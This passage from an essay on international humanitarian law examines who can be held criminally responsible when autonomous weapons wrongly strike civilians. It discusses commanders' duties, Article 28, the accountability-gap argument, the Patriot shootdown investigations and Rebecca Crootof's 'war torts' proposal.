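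How much control a commander needs depends on the weapon and where it is used. Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could restrict it to stretches of road far from towns and to hours with little traffic, put up roadblocks, and reserve human-piloted helicopters for the towns. To use the weapon closer to a town, the commander might have to mark areas where it may not fire, or have a person supervise it. If jamming could break the link to the weapon, the commander would decide beforehand whether it should keep attacking or stop.

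Miller accepts that a commander may not be liable for a completely unforeseeable error, but argues that the same error can be unforeseeable only once. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray through an unexpected fault, that is a tragedy but probably not a violation. The commander must then have someone find the cause and prevent a repetition, and may be criminally liable for continuing to use the bombs otherwise. Investigators must therefore be able to work out why an autonomous weapon's software acted as it did. If they cannot, Miller thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

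Miller's account is useful on what commanders should do and gives armies a reason to look for faults, but it is less successful on who is criminally liable. Miller treats a commander's failure to prevent a weapon's wrongful strikes much like a failure to prevent soldiers' crimes, but Article 28 requires a crime by the commander's forces. Holding the commander liable for personally committing a crime would require showing that the commander had the guilty state of mind for that crime.

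The claim that an error is unforeseeable only once also depends on what counts as the same error. After the lorry incident, the army knows about one faulty radio, but perhaps not about a fishing boat whose radar fails in a different way. If 50 munitions with the same software are in the air that night, several may make the "first" mistake before anyone has investigated it.

### Whether a gap in blame makes a weapon unlawful

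Some critics conclude that nobody may use a weapon if there could be no one to blame for its wrongful killings. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war is fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini make accountability central to their legal account, in which one function of human control is to ensure that courts can hold someone criminally responsible. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), the philosopher Seumas Miller argues on moral grounds for prohibiting weapons that leave people no chance to intervene, but accepts some supervised ones under strict conditions.

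The legal version of this argument starts from states' duty under the Geneva Conventions to prosecute grave breaches. If autonomous weapons often killed civilians and there was never anyone to prosecute, that duty would lose much of its deterrent effect. Families would also have no trial in which to learn what had happened.

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the duty to prosecute applies when a person has committed a crime, and that accidents without a culprit happen with every kind of weapon. The Patriot shootdowns are an example, and the system stayed in service after them. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a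 reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, which he thought unfair. US Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

The defenders have the better reading of existing law. No general rule of IHL makes a weapon unlawful just because it might cause an accident for which nobody is to blame, and such a rule would also outlaw guided bombs. But a weapon whose mistakes nobody can explain is still hard to use lawfully, because the commander cannot learn from one wrongful strike what to expect from the next, and so cannot judge whether the limits on the weapon are tight enough.

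States could also close part of the gap without deciding whom to punish. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious harm caused by its autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. In the case of the relief lorry, the two families would then have a claim against the state that launched the munition.
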